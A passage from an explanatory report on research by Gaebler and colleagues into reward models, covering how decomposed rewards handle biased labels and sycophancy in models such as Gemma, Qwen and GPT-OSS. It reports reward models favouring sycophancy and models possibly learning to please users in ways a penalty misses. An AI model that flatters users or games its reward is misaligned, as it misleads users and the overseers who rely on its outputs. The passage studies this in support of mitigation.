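Gaebler and colleagues compared these with a reward built from separate scores for behaviours such as accuracy and unequal treatment. One score measured whether the model treated similar people differently because of their gender, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward could penalise unequal treatment but could not directly reward stereotypes. Language models trained with this reward changed little as the labels became more biased. The same labels therefore produced different policies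 depending on which features the reward model could use.

A reward built from separate scores can still favor sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues fitted such rewards to rankings by three language models, which were guided by written principles that discouraged sycophancy. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers scored sycophancy by comparing a model's response with new responses to the same request with the user's opinion removed. When they added a penalty on this score, all three language models became much less likely to change their ratings of a text to suit the user.

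That result makes sycophancy look easier to correct than the attempt to remove a single direction does, but the method requires someone to define the unwanted behaviour and have a way to detect it. The experiments also selected answers from a fixed set of candidates. In full reinforcement learning, a language model keeps producing new answers and might learn to please the user in ways that the sycophancy score misses.
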